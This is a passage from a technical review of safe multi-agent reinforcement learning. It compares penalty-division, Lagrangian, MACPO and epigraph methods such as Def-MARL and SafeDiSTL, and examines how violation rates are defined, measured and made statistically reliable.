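In transport, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two constrained methods. The smallest gain, with three obstacles, is uncertain because the rates varied more between seeds than between the methods. In navigation, SafeDiSTL had about a third more safe successes, a gain of 11.1 percentage points that the paper's abstract gives as 11.1%. The gain came from reaching the destination more often, in 72% of episodes against 53%. The two methods kept the network connected about equally often, in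 55% and 57% of episodes.

In the traffic task, the team completed 50% more trips than MACPO's team and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. All three teams kept the centre below its limit nearly all the time.

### How much comes from dividing the penalty

These comparisons change several things at once. Both constrained baselines use a cost for every unsafe step instead of the running maximum, and they train a separate network for each agent instead of SafeDiSTL's single shared network. The paper's ablations are more informative because they keep the shared network and the running-maximum cost. They divide the cost equally and adjust the penalty weight either in fixed steps or with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size.

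| Task | How the cost is divided | Reached goal | Kept constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | equally, fixed steps | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| | equally, Adam | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| | by influence | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| Navigation | equally, fixed steps | 54.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| | equally, Adam | 50.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| | by influence | 71.9% | 54.7% | 43.9% |

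The best evidence for dividing the penalty among agents according to their influence comes from Transport. When agents shared the penalty equally, the team usually kept the package clear of the obstacle but almost never delivered it, as we would expect from the deadlock example. With two obstacles, the safe success rate was at most 4.1% with equal shares, compared with 16.2% with shares based on influence.

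In navigation, equal shares led to the opposite failure, in which the teams often reached the destination but let the network break. However, the difference of about 41 percentage points exaggerates the value of dividing the penalty. MAPPO-Lagrangian also penalizes every agent equally and achieved 32.8%, so equal shares can work much better on this task than they did in the ablations.

In traffic, dividing the penalty by influence seems to have brought no benefit. With equal shares and fixed steps, the team completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 71.4% for shares based on influence. It spent 0.5% as much time over the centre's limit as MAPPO did, compared with 0.3% for shares based on influence. The 50 to 68% gain over the baselines must therefore come from something else, such as the running-maximum cost or the shared network.

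In this task, the rule for adjusting the penalty weight mattered more than how the cost was divided. With equal shares and Adam, the traffic team completed as many trips as MAPPO and exceeded the limit for just as long, so it effectively ignored the constraint. Since one setting can change the result this much, the ablations would be more convincing if the researchers had tuned the equal-share versions separately for each task.

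### Influence, fault and the cost of giving way

The method needs gradients through the equations of motion, which are hard to obtain when objects touch, slip or stick. The transport simulator avoids this problem by using smooth contact forces. *SafeDiSTL* suggests that other simulators could estimate the gradients by changing each action slightly and running the simulation again, though this would take many more runs.

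More fundamentally, the shares measure only the size of an agent's influence. Suppose one robot pushes the payload toward an obstacle and another pushes it away, and small changes in their actions would affect the margin equally. Both receive the same penalty, even though the second robot was preventing a deeper collision. The method was meant to avoid blaming helpful and harmful agents equally, but it can still do so in cases like this.

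Counterfactual methods avoid this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers two vehicles that collide after each ran the same risk of not braking. If only one of them could have prevented the collision by itself, it bears more of the responsibility. The paper divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds to the groups it could join. The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so an exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation.

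Teng and colleagues compare each car's action with what a safe reference policy would have done, and hold the car responsible only for the risk it added. A car that reduced the risk is not penalized. Even when attribution is correct, the agents may be unable to carry out all the resulting corrections together, so the algorithm checks this before it changes the policies. In dense simulated traffic, the method raised the success rate by 66% and cut the crash rate by 56%, each relative to the best competing method on that measure. The system has several other new parts, so these figures do not show how much the attribution contributed.

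The agent that caused a conflict may not be the best one to resolve it. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, only one of which has an urgent package. If they share the penalty equally, both wait. If the robot without an urgent package bears a larger share, it gives way and the other can go through. The paper's algorithm learns the shares by trying out a few training updates and measuring how they affect the agents' total reward.

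Giving each agent its own adjustable penalty weight does not tailor the penalty to each agent if all the weights respond to the same team cost. In a task where three buildings shared a limit on electricity use, Cao and colleagues found that such weights started equal and stayed equal, so the results were identical to those with a single weight. When each building's share of the penalty was learned instead, more of it fell on two buildings that were overcooling their rooms and could save electricity while becoming more comfortable.

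In a driving task with four cars and a limit of 1 safety event per thousand steps, the learned shares led to 0.89 events, compared with 1.02 for equal shares and 1.34 for separate weights. They also gave the highest total reward, but the results varied so much across the six seeds that the ranking is uncertain. The learned shares also don't change with the situation, so a car has the same share of the penalty at a junction where it should give way as at one where it should go first.

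## Training methods that keep the task and safety signals apart

Dividing a penalty among the agents changes who receives it, but each agent still learns from one sum of reward and penalty. Several training methods instead estimate task performance and safety with separate networks and combine the estimates only when updating the policy. One reason is that neural networks have difficulty predicting a penalty that switches on abruptly.

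### A cliff in the value function

Many learning algorithms train a critic, or value network, to predict future reward or cost from the current state. Suppose an agent drives past an obstacle, and each step of contact adds a penalty of 10. The future penalty is 0 if the agent's path just clears the obstacle, but 10 if the agent starts slightly to the side and grazes it for one step. The true value function therefore jumps by 10 between two almost identical states. A network's output varies continuously, so it replaces the jump with a steep slope and predicts the wrong values for states on both sides.

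Randomness in the agents' actions smooths the cliff in the value function, because the chance of contact then rises gradually as an agent gets closer. The problem is more serious for Wang and colleagues, whose continuous-time method uses the slope of the value function directly. Their method relies on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to how quickly that value changes as the state changes, and this rate of change does not exist at a cliff.

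Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem with two masses on springs. Each agent pushes one mass, and the team has to bring both to rest at the centre with little force. The first mass must never be more than 0.02 units ahead of the second. One version of their method treated this constraint separately, while another added a penalty of 10 to the cost for each step that violated it. They compared both versions with a reference solution on the states of a single trajectory. The version with separate signals closely matched the reference values and actions. The penalty version's actions were unstable, and its value predictions were so far out of scale that the researchers divided them by 20 to plot them.

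The cliff is probably not the only cause. Training divides the task cost by 30 but leaves the penalty at 10. If the masses are one unit from the centre on opposite sides, the scaled task cost is about 0.33 per step, so the penalty for one step of violation equals the task cost of about 30 such steps. A network that learns the sum of the two should predict large values if its own policy often breaks the constraint, even if its predictions are perfect. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the policy broke it.

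The reference solution is also flawed. It comes from a standard formula for linear systems that ignores the constraint, and the appendix adds a correction for states near the limit. The correction is meant to immediately change how fast the masses are approaching each other, but a force changes velocity only over time, so the correction formula, as printed, divides by zero. The reference is therefore reliable only where the unconstrained solution obeys the constraint.

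### Lagrangian training

In Lagrangian training, a multiplier λ replaces the fixed penalty weight β. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(K − d)),

where K is the team's average safety cost, d is the budget and α is the multiplier's learning rate. With α = 0.1 and a budget of 2, an average cost of 4 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 1 lowers it by 0.1.

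MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced together with MACPO, applies this idea to teams. The team first collects a batch of episodes. One network estimates the return, and separate networks estimate each agent's safety costs. From these estimates, the algorithm calculates two advantages for each action: how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in that state, and how much more safety cost. It then goes through the agents in random order and scores each agent's actions by

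A = A_reward − λ × A_cost.

An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5 scores 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 at λ = 1, so the agent learns to repeat it. At λ = 5 the same action scores 2 − 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the agent learns to avoid it.

Each update gives an agent no further credit for changing an action's probability by more than 20%, which keeps the new policy close to the old one. The algorithm updates an agent's policy and multipliers five times, adjusts the reward advantages to account for that agent's new behavior, and moves on to the next agent. After updating every agent, it trains the value networks on the same batch.

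With separate networks, the estimates of reward and safety cost remain valid when λ changes, whereas a network trained on the weighted sum would have to relearn its predictions. But the policy still learns from a weighted sum. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that this coupling can be sensitive and can blur the distinction between task and constraint. The cliff also remains, because the safety cost that the separate network has to predict still jumps from 0 to 1.

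The multiplier also reacts late. It keeps rising as long as the safety cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It peaks when the cost gets back down to the limit, and by then the penalty is too heavy. The cost drops well below the limit, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cycle starts again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed these oscillations when training single robots. They added two terms from control engineering, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how quickly the cost is changing. This damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations during training.

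### Why a zero budget is a special case

If the budget is zero, the update becomes λ ← λ + αK. The average safety cost K is never negative, so violations raise λ and nothing lowers it. Agents that explore at random will almost always cause a few more violations, so λ keeps rising. Zhang and colleagues identify this rise as a source of unstable training, because the safety part of each policy update grows in proportion to λ. A collision late in training can therefore change the policy far more than the same collision early on. As with a heavy fixed penalty, a rising λ may not change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to learn.

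The published settings for MAPPO-Lagrangian differ widely. Gu and colleagues' pseudocode resets the multiplier to zero for each agent in every round, but their list of settings gives a starting value of 0.78. The list also gives a learning rate of 10⁻³, while the official code uses 10⁻⁷. Over 100,000 updates with an average excess of 1, the multiplier would rise by 100 at the first rate and by 0.01 at the second. If two papers compare their methods with "MAPPO-Lagrangian", one may therefore be using an adaptive penalty and the other a practically fixed one.

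With the learning rate in the code, starting the multiplier at 1 and at 5 led to the same two failures as light and heavy fixed penalties. Zhang and colleagues then raised the learning rate to 0.003, the lowest rate at which the method did not ignore the constraint, and started the multiplier at 0.78. Task cost and safety fluctuated much more during training than with Def-MARL, and this version performed worst of all the methods in the three-agent particle tasks.

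They also tested replacing the sum of violations with the worst violation in an episode, using learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest rate produced an unsafe team. The two higher rates made training unstable and led to much higher task costs than Def-MARL's. The multiplier kept rising throughout. It is unclear whether the zero budget explains this, because Def-MARL's measure of the worst violation is negative for a safe team, which should allow the multiplier to fall.

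A small positive budget lets the multiplier fall again but permits some violations. For teams, the duality gap can also mean that no multiplier produces the right joint policy.

### MACPO: small steps inside the budget

MACPO is designed to choose each policy update so that the team stays within its budget throughout training, rather than reacting only after the team exceeds it.

The agents update one at a time, in random order. Each looks for the policy that most improves the team's expected reward, given the changes its teammates have just made. It searches only among policies close to its current one, because estimates from old episodes become unreliable when behavior changes a lot. The new policy's predicted safety cost, plus a margin for error, must be within budget, and the policy must also leave enough margin for its teammates' constraints.

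The margin comes from a bound on how much an agent's cost can rise:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν × (total policy change),

where the algorithm measures policy change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in the state where they differ most. The factor ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage of any action. Gu and colleagues' theorem states that, under this procedure, the expected return never falls and every joint policy satisfies all the constraints.

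The proof requires the team to start with a safe policy and to know the exact advantage of every action in every state. It also allows only tiny policy changes. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If the budget is 5 and the team currently has no safety cost, the total policy change can be at most 5/39,600, or about 0.00013. With a budget of zero, the permitted change is zero whenever the agents' actions can affect their safety costs, so a safe team stays safe but cannot learn.

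The bound can also fail when one agent endangers another. Suppose agent 1 is parked and its actions have no effect, while agent 2 can drive into it, and only agent 1 incurs the safety cost. All of agent 1's cost advantages are zero, so the bound implies that its cost will not rise, whatever agent 2 learns to do. The bound fails here because its proof estimates the change in an agent's cost from that agent's actions alone, although its teammates' actions also affect the next state. Assigning the cost of the crash to agent 2 as well would cover this case.

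The practical version of MACPO takes steps large enough to be useful, but it loses the guarantee. It limits the average policy change over sampled states instead of the largest change in any state. In the running tasks, this limit is 0.0065 per agent, about 50 times the total in the example above. The algorithm drops the error margins and treats reward and safety cost as linear functions of the network's parameters. It then tests the proposed update on the collected data and shortens the step if the update fails. If the policy still exceeds the budget, a recovery step reduces the safety cost and ignores reward.

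Without the margins, agents that share a cost can together exceed its budget. If a robot's safety cost is 3 and its budget is 5, each of three agents may plan a change that adds 2, raising the cost to 9. Only the limit on step size keeps such errors small. Gu and colleagues' experiments also started with unsafe policies, which the theorem does not cover. The teams soon learned to meet their constraints, so the practical algorithm can work well, but only experiments support this. The running tasks used MACPO budgets from 0.2 to 5, so they did not test a budget of zero.

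### The epigraph form

Def-MARL and the method of Wang and colleagues avoid a multiplier altogether. Let L(π) again be the task cost of a joint policy π, and let H(π) be its worst violation, the highest value that the constraint function reaches at any moment. The problem is to

minimise L(π) subject to H(π) ≤ 0.

The first step is to introduce a number z that the task cost may not exceed, and to make z as small as possible:

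minimise z subject to H(π) ≤ 0 and L(π) ≤ z.

This has the same solution, because the smallest possible z is the task cost of the best safe policy. Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of H(π) and L(π) − z is at most zero. A suitable policy exists for a given z if the best policy can bring that larger number down to zero or below. The problem therefore becomes

minimise z subject to min over π of max{H(π), L(π) − z} ≤ 0.

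The method takes its name from a function's epigraph, the set of points on or above its graph. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given z, and the outer problem is to find the smallest z that works.

Suppose that in the earlier example, Team A's agents overlap by up to 0.05 units, while Team B's always stay at least 0.1 units apart. A third, very cautious team, Team C, keeps its agents 0.4 units apart but has a task cost of 50. The table shows max{H, L − z} for each team.

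| Bound z | Team A (cost 30, overlaps) | Team B (cost 36, safe) | Team C (cost 50, very cautious) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 | 6 | 20 | Team A |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0 | 14 | Team B |
| 45 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 5 | Team B |
| 60 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.4 | Team C |

The smallest z at which any team reaches zero is 36, and Team B is the right answer. If z is too low, no team can satisfy both conditions, and the unsafe team comes closest. If z is far too high, every team is well within the bound on task cost, so the inner problem selects the team with the widest safety margin.

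Each policy update reduces whichever of the two terms is larger. Unlike a large multiplier, a large z does not make the updates larger, because z is only subtracted from the task cost. The form can also reach trade-offs that no weighted sum can. In the earlier example with task cost cos x and a limit of 0.5 on sin x, setting z to about 0.87 makes the correct answer, π/6, the only optimum.

The epigraph form can also remove the cliff, but only if the constraint function changes continuously. A path that clears an obstacle by 0.001 units and one that overlaps it by 0.001 then have nearly equal worst violations, −0.001 and +0.001. Wang and colleagues assume a continuous function in their theory, but the safety costs they list for the running robots are 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues deliberately make their constraint function jump from −0.5 to 0.5 at contact. Def-MARL trained stably anyway, so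 something else must explain its success, such as the absence of a growing multiplier.

### How Def-MARL chooses z

Def-MARL trains one policy for many values of z. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm picks z at random from a set range. After each step it subtracts the task cost that the team has just incurred,

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − lₜ,

so z acts as the team's remaining allowance. The policy network receives z as an input and learns to behave cautiously when the allowance is large and more aggressively when it is small.

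When the trained team acts, each agent searches at every step for the smallest z at which its safety network predicts no violation. In theory, the agents should then share their z values and all use the largest, so that the agent that needs the most caution sets z for everyone. In practice, sharing made little difference. With 512 agents, 99.9% stayed safe with sharing and 99.5% without it.

The search depends on the safety network's predictions, so Zhang and colleagues require a predicted safety margin to allow for errors. In the task where three agents spread out along a line, 98.6% of agents stayed safe with the standard margin and 93.4% without it.

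The range for z also matters. In a task where three agents had to cover three goals, reducing the upper limit to a quarter of its usual value lowered the share of safe agents from 99.0% to 93.8%, because the team sometimes needed a larger allowance than any it had seen in training. Doubling the limit left safety unchanged but raised the task cost from 0.162 to 0.228. The results changed little when the limit was between half and one and a half times its usual value. The claim that Def-MARL uses the same settings everywhere does not hold for this limit. For the running robots, the researchers set it by training teams without a constraint, recording the largest task cost and doubling it.

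### How Wang and colleagues choose z

Wang and colleagues calculate z during training, which makes the search at every step of execution unnecessary. One of their networks predicts the future task cost from the current state and another predicts the worst future violation. Neither network receives z as an input, and nor does the policy. The algorithm looks for the smallest z at which

max{predicted violation, predicted task cost − z} ≤ 0.

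If the safety network predicts no violation, the algorithm sets z to the predicted task cost. If it predicts a violation, no z can satisfy the condition, and the algorithm uses the upper limit of z's range. In effect, training concentrates on avoiding violations where the network predicts them and on reducing task cost elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues show this in a task where two agents have to reach their own targets. After 1,000 training episodes, the team often entered unsafe states and z stayed at its upper limit. After 12,000, z was at the limit for only part of the trajectory. After 23,000, the whole trajectory was safe, and z fell smoothly as the agents approached their targets.

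They also tested the effect of a wrong z by training teams in two particle tasks with z set above or below the calculated value by 20% or 50% of the upper limit. Values that were too low greatly increased the violation rate and only slightly reduced the task cost. Values that were too high reduced violations but raised the task cost. This matches the pattern in the table above. Since z normally equals the predicted task cost, a network that underestimates this cost may have the same effect as setting z too low. The calculated z probably also left some violations, since higher values reduced them.

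Wang and colleagues compared their method on three particle tasks with a version that sampled z at random, as Def-MARL does. The random version had lower cumulative rewards, and its results varied more between seeds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the same state calls for different actions at different values of z, and with variable time steps a small change in z can alter the whole trajectory. Zhang and colleagues found random sampling stable in their tasks, which used fixed time steps, so the disadvantage may be specific to continuous time. Wang and colleagues' comparison also relies on the ambiguous combined training score.

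*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) keeps the search for z. It uses separate safety networks for the human and the robot and finds z by repeatedly halving its range, with a small safety margin.

### Shields and barrier functions

Another approach leaves the task policy alone and corrects its actions before the agents carry them out. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A control barrier function limits how quickly an agent may approach danger, for example by letting two robots close the gap between them by at most half its current width per second. If designers know the physics well enough to build a valid shield in advance, it can guarantee safety during both training and use. Zhang and colleagues warn that this takes expert knowledge and is especially difficult for teams. The correction may also work against the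 task. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor, a shield may stop both and leave them deadlocked. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) mention this risk for their own method, which adds a learned correction to a policy trained only for the task. They claim zero violations in the abstract but report a violation rate of 3.3% in their results, down from 31.2% without the correction.

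### Separate signals and the finished policy

None of these methods shows that the finished policy is safe. A settled multiplier means that the average safety cost was near the budget in recent training episodes, when the agents were still exploring. MACPO's update and both epigraph methods depend on networks that predict safety, which can be wrong in the states that matter most. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee requires an optimal policy and value function and does not hold when training is inexact. Def-MARL was trained to allow no violations, yet about 2% of its agents became unsafe in the simulated Corridor task.

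A policy that is safe in its training environment may also fail in a slightly different one. When Wang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agents' movements, low noise made little difference to task cost or violations, but medium and high noise led to unstable or failed policies, even though the method had kept the task and safety signals apart throughout training.

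## How violation rates are defined and how far they can be trusted

To measure how safe a trained team is, researchers run it and count its violations. Wang and colleagues run it for N = 100 evaluation episodes and mark each episode τ with

v(τ) = 1 if kₜ > 0 at any step t, and 0 otherwise,

where kₜ is the safety penalty at step t. Their violation rate is the average of these marks:

violation rate = (1/N) Σᵢ v(τᵢ).

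One step of contact counts as much toward the violation rate as fifty steps. The rate also doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so raising the collision penalty from 10 to 50 changes the training score of any team that collides, but not its violation rate.

### What sets off the count

The rate depends on what triggers the penalty. In the running tasks, being close to a wall is enough to trigger it, so the rate could reach 100% without any contact. In the particle tasks, the printed formula penalizes only overlap with an obstacle, although the surrounding text also mentions collisions between agents. The cooperative navigation task has no obstacles, so the formula, taken literally, would give every team there a violation rate of zero.

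Wang and colleagues apply the same test, k > 0, to graded penalties. This works for a hinge, which stays at zero until contact, but other graded signals can cross zero at a point other than the safety limit. For the two masses on springs, they log a smooth signal that turns positive once the first mass is less than 0.02 units behind the second, although the rule allows it to be up to 0.02 units ahead. Counting positive values would treat a 0.04-unit band of safe states as violations.

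The graded signal for the particle tasks can miss collisions. For each obstacle, it adds 10 times the depth of any overlap, or subtracts a quarter of the gap if there is none. An agent that overlaps one obstacle by 0.01 while staying 0.5 away from another gets 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025, which would not count as a violation. Neither signal is part of the reward. The simple step penalties are a safer basis for the violation rate.

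A simulator can also miss a violation that begins and ends between two checks. *SafeDiSTL* guards against this in its navigation task, where the longest link in the team's communication network may not exceed 3.5 metres. It checks that link several times within each control step and counts a violation once the link reaches 3.325 metres. Two agents can move apart by at most 0.06 metres between checks, so with a 0.175-metre margin the link cannot exceed the limit unnoticed. As a result, some episodes count as violations even though the link never exceeded 3.5 metres.

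### The same episodes under different measures

Other papers use different measures. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate, the share of agents that stay safe throughout an episode. Papers on constrained learning usually compare the mean safety cost with a budget, as Tomilin and colleagues do over 128 evaluation episodes. *SafeDiSTL* reports the safe success rate, which also requires the team to finish its task.

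These measures can disagree about the same episodes. Suppose three teams of four agents each run ten episodes, with a safety cost of 1 for every step on which any agents touch and a budget of 1 per episode. The Red team finishes its task in eight episodes, but in three of those, two agents touch for one step. The Blue team finishes in six episodes with no contact, but in two of its unfinished episodes, all four agents touch for ten steps. The Parked team never moves.

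| Measure | Red | Blue | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Agents safe throughout | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean safety cost | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Safety cost in the worst tenth of episodes | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Task success | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Safe success rate | 50% | 60% | 0% |

Blue has a lower violation rate than Red because it has fewer bad episodes. But Blue's bad episodes involve more agents and last longer, so Red does better on the next three measures, and only Red meets the budget. Blue does better on safe success because Red's contacts all happen in episodes that would otherwise have succeeded.

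*Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for single agents following written directions through a building, calls such episodes dirty successes and reports them as a share of all successes. Red's share is 3/8, or 37.5%, and Blue's is zero. The same calculation on *SafeDiSTL*'s transport task with one obstacle gives about 88% for the team trained without a safety cost and about 16% for *SafeDiSTL*'s own method.

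The worst-tenth measure comes from *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026). They trained single agents in a survival game where some profitable actions, such as killing harmless creatures, count as violations. The four training approaches they compared were indistinguishable in average return and average number of violations, but differed in their worst tenth of episodes. At similar returns, an agent trained to respect a budget of one violation within each episode averaged 1.04 violations in its worst tenth. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier, which limits only the average, had 1.14, and one trained with a fixed weight had 2.20.

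### Violations on the way to a safe policy

All of these figures describe a finished policy. If training takes place on real machines, the violations along the way matter too. Tomilin and colleagues measure them with cumulative violation:

CumViol = (1 / dT) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where C(t) is the average safety cost per episode after t steps of training, d is the budget and T is the length of training. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average. Suppose that researchers evaluate Red and Blue at five equally spaced points in training. Red's average cost falls from 6 to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0.3, while Blue's is 2 every time. With a budget of 1, Red's excesses are 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0, for a cumulative violation of 1.8, and Blue's is 1.0. Red ends within its budget but breaks it by more along the way.

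The same thing happened in Tomilin and colleagues' single-robot experiments. When a humanoid had to run under a speed limit, three of the four constrained methods they compared exceeded the budget during training, although all four met it by the end. One of the three, P3O, learned fastest on average across the tasks, but its average excess on the humanoid task was larger than the budget itself.

The measure divides by the budget, so it does not work when the budget is zero, and the plain average cost would have to replace it. It also uses periodic evaluations of the policy, which may differ from the robot's training episodes.

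Belouadah and colleagues report a "violation frequency", which is the share of training rounds whose average cost exceeds the budget, rather than a violation rate. The measure excludes the first 30% of training, when violations are probably most common. They also report how long a policy takes to get back within budget after exceeding it, which distinguishes brief lapses from long ones.

### Larger teams and longer episodes

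In a large team, the share of safe agents can be high even if nearly every episode contains a violation. Zhang and colleagues trained Def-MARL with eight agents and tested it with up to 512, enlarging the space in proportion so that the agents were no more crowded. They report only the share of safe agents for these tests. If each agent stays safe with probability s, independently of the others, a team of N agents completes a share sᴺ of its episodes without a violation. With s = 0.995 and 512 agents, that share is about 8%.

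| Agents | Agents safe throughout | Unsafe agents per episode | Violation-free episodes if agents fail independently | Violation-free episodes if they fail in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% | 97% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% | 77% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% | 28% |

Independence is a rough assumption because a collision between two agents makes both unsafe. If all failures came from separate two-agent collisions, 2.6 unsafe agents per episode would mean an average of 1.3 collisions, and about 28% of episodes would have none. Pile-ups and unusually difficult starting positions would concentrate the failures into fewer episodes, while an agent that hits an obstacle fails alone. With the same average, no episode would be free of violations if the failures were spread evenly, and 99.5% of episodes would be if all 512 agents always failed together.

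The 8% is also sensitive to small errors in the safety rate, which Zhang and colleagues give as 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If failures are independent, 2% of episodes would have no violation at a safety rate of 99.2%, and 36% would have none at 99.8%. Each agent would have to be safe 99.998% of the time for 99% of episodes to have no violations.

The better measure depends on who is using it. A passenger in one of 512 vehicles needs the per-vehicle rate, but the operator of a warehouse that shuts down after any crash needs the rate for the whole team.

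Longer episodes raise the violation rate in a similar way. If a team has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, about 5% of 50-step episodes contain at least one. This rises to nearly 10% for 100 steps, the length of Wang and colleagues' running tasks, and to 63% for the 1,000 steps that Gu and colleagues used. Violation rates from benchmarks with different episode lengths therefore can't be compared without adjustment.

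One adjustment is to divide violations by how much the team did. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026), which tests teams of small cars, counts collisions per 100 metres travelled and measures how many of those metres a car drove outside its lane. It also reports average speed, because a team could lower its collision rate by driving very slowly.

A violation rate can also be defined by dividing the number of violations by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. *SafeManip* (2026) does this for single robots that handle objects. In one of its simulators, an episode contained between 8.3 and 18.8 events that tested the rules on collisions and contact, but only 1.5 to 2.2 that tested whether the robot released an object stably. If a robot has a 1% risk at each of 15 possible collisions and a 5% risk at each of two releases, collisions occur in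 14% of episodes and bad releases in about 10%, even though each release is five times as likely to go wrong.

### How many episodes are enough?

A measured violation rate of zero may only mean that the test was short. If each episode has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate, which is roughly 3/n.

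| Episodes without a violation | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues flew Def-MARL on three real drones through a corridor from 16 starting positions, and it succeeded every time. This is encouraging, but a policy that fails one flight in ten would still have a 19% chance of the same result. Rates above zero are uncertain too, since five violations in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%.

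A single collision can account for a small difference between methods. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues used three training seeds and 32 starting conditions, which gives 288 individual results for a team of three. In Corridor, 97.9% of agents stayed safe, which matches six unsafe agents out of 288. When the agents shared their z values, 98.6% stayed safe, which matches four. One fewer collision between two agents would explain the difference.

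### Episodes and training seeds

More evaluation episodes give a better estimate for one trained policy, but they do not show whether training again would produce an equally safe one. Training depends on random numbers, so researchers repeat it with different seeds. Suppose they train S teams and evaluate each for n episodes. The standard error of the average violation rate p is then approximately

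√( σ²/S + p(1 − p)/(Sn) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true violation rate between seeds. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term.

Wang and colleagues average over eight seeds. If seven of the eight teams never had a violation and the eighth had one in 40% of its episodes, the average would be 5%, although no team would have a rate close to that. Treating all 800 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, but calculating it from the variation between teams would give 5 points. Someone who trains one team needs to know how often training produces an unsafe team. Even if all eight teams had no violations, that could still happen in up to 31% of training runs.

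In *SafeDiSTL*'s transport task with two obstacles, the safe success rate averaged 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points across six seeds. Each policy ran from the same 500 starting positions, so chance within the evaluation would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. Nearly all of the variation therefore came from training.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how much extra seeds narrow the 95% confidence interval around the final reward and safety cost. Across eight tasks, the interval extended about 90% of the average to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds could also make results look more certain than they were. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

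Many papers give too little information for a reader to judge this uncertainty. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative learning and found that a third of them gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many also didn't report how often they evaluated the team during training, or how many episodes they used.

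### Why training episodes are a poor test

Counting violations during training takes less computation than running separate evaluations, but the counts include the effects of exploration noise. In a narrow gap, noise can cause a collision that the finished policy would avoid. Noise can also prevent collisions, because two robots with the same policy that meet head-on may keep dodging into each other's path until noise breaks the symmetry. *SafeDiSTL* removes the noise for evaluation by having each agent take the centre of its action distribution, which is the right test if the agents will act that way in use.

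The policy also changes throughout training, so a violation rate over the last 1,000 training episodes is an average over many slightly different joint policies. Researchers keep only one of them.

Training rules can also distort the count. In one of Singh and colleagues' set-ups, an episode ends at the first violation, so no episode can contain more than one. They therefore score every agent in a separate environment, where a detector counts violations but gives no reward and never ends the episode. They do not use the game's achievement flags, which record only the first kill of each type of creature. They also test the detector on an agent that never attacks and one that always does. A similar test would have caught the bug in older Farama Foundation code that counts each agent as colliding with itself.

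The choice of which saved version of a policy to evaluate can also bias the result. Wang and colleagues save a checkpoint every 1,000 episodes over 30,000 episodes of training but do not specify which one they evaluate. If the penalty is light, choosing by training score favors a fast team with occasional collisions over a slower, safe one, as with Teams A and B.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured violation rate tends to understate the true rate. Suppose all 30 checkpoints have a true rate of 5%, and the researchers test each for 100 episodes. Any one checkpoint has a 3.7% chance of showing at most one violation, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about 68%, if their results are independent. Reporting that checkpoint's result would understate the true rate by a factor of at least five.

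Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias. Gorsane and colleagues recommend running the best joint policy on ten times as many episodes as in the evaluations during training. However, the new episodes usually come from the same simulator, so they test the team on new starting positions but seldom on new surroundings.

### Severity, near misses and standing still

Even a precise violation rate doesn't measure how severe the violations were. A graze counts the same as a crash at full speed, and the rate doesn't distinguish one long contact from many short ones. *Successful but Unsafe* makes the second distinction by counting both collision steps and collision events, where an event is an unbroken run of collision steps. A robot that scrapes along a wall for 20 steps has one collision event, while a robot that hits the wall 20 separate times has 20.

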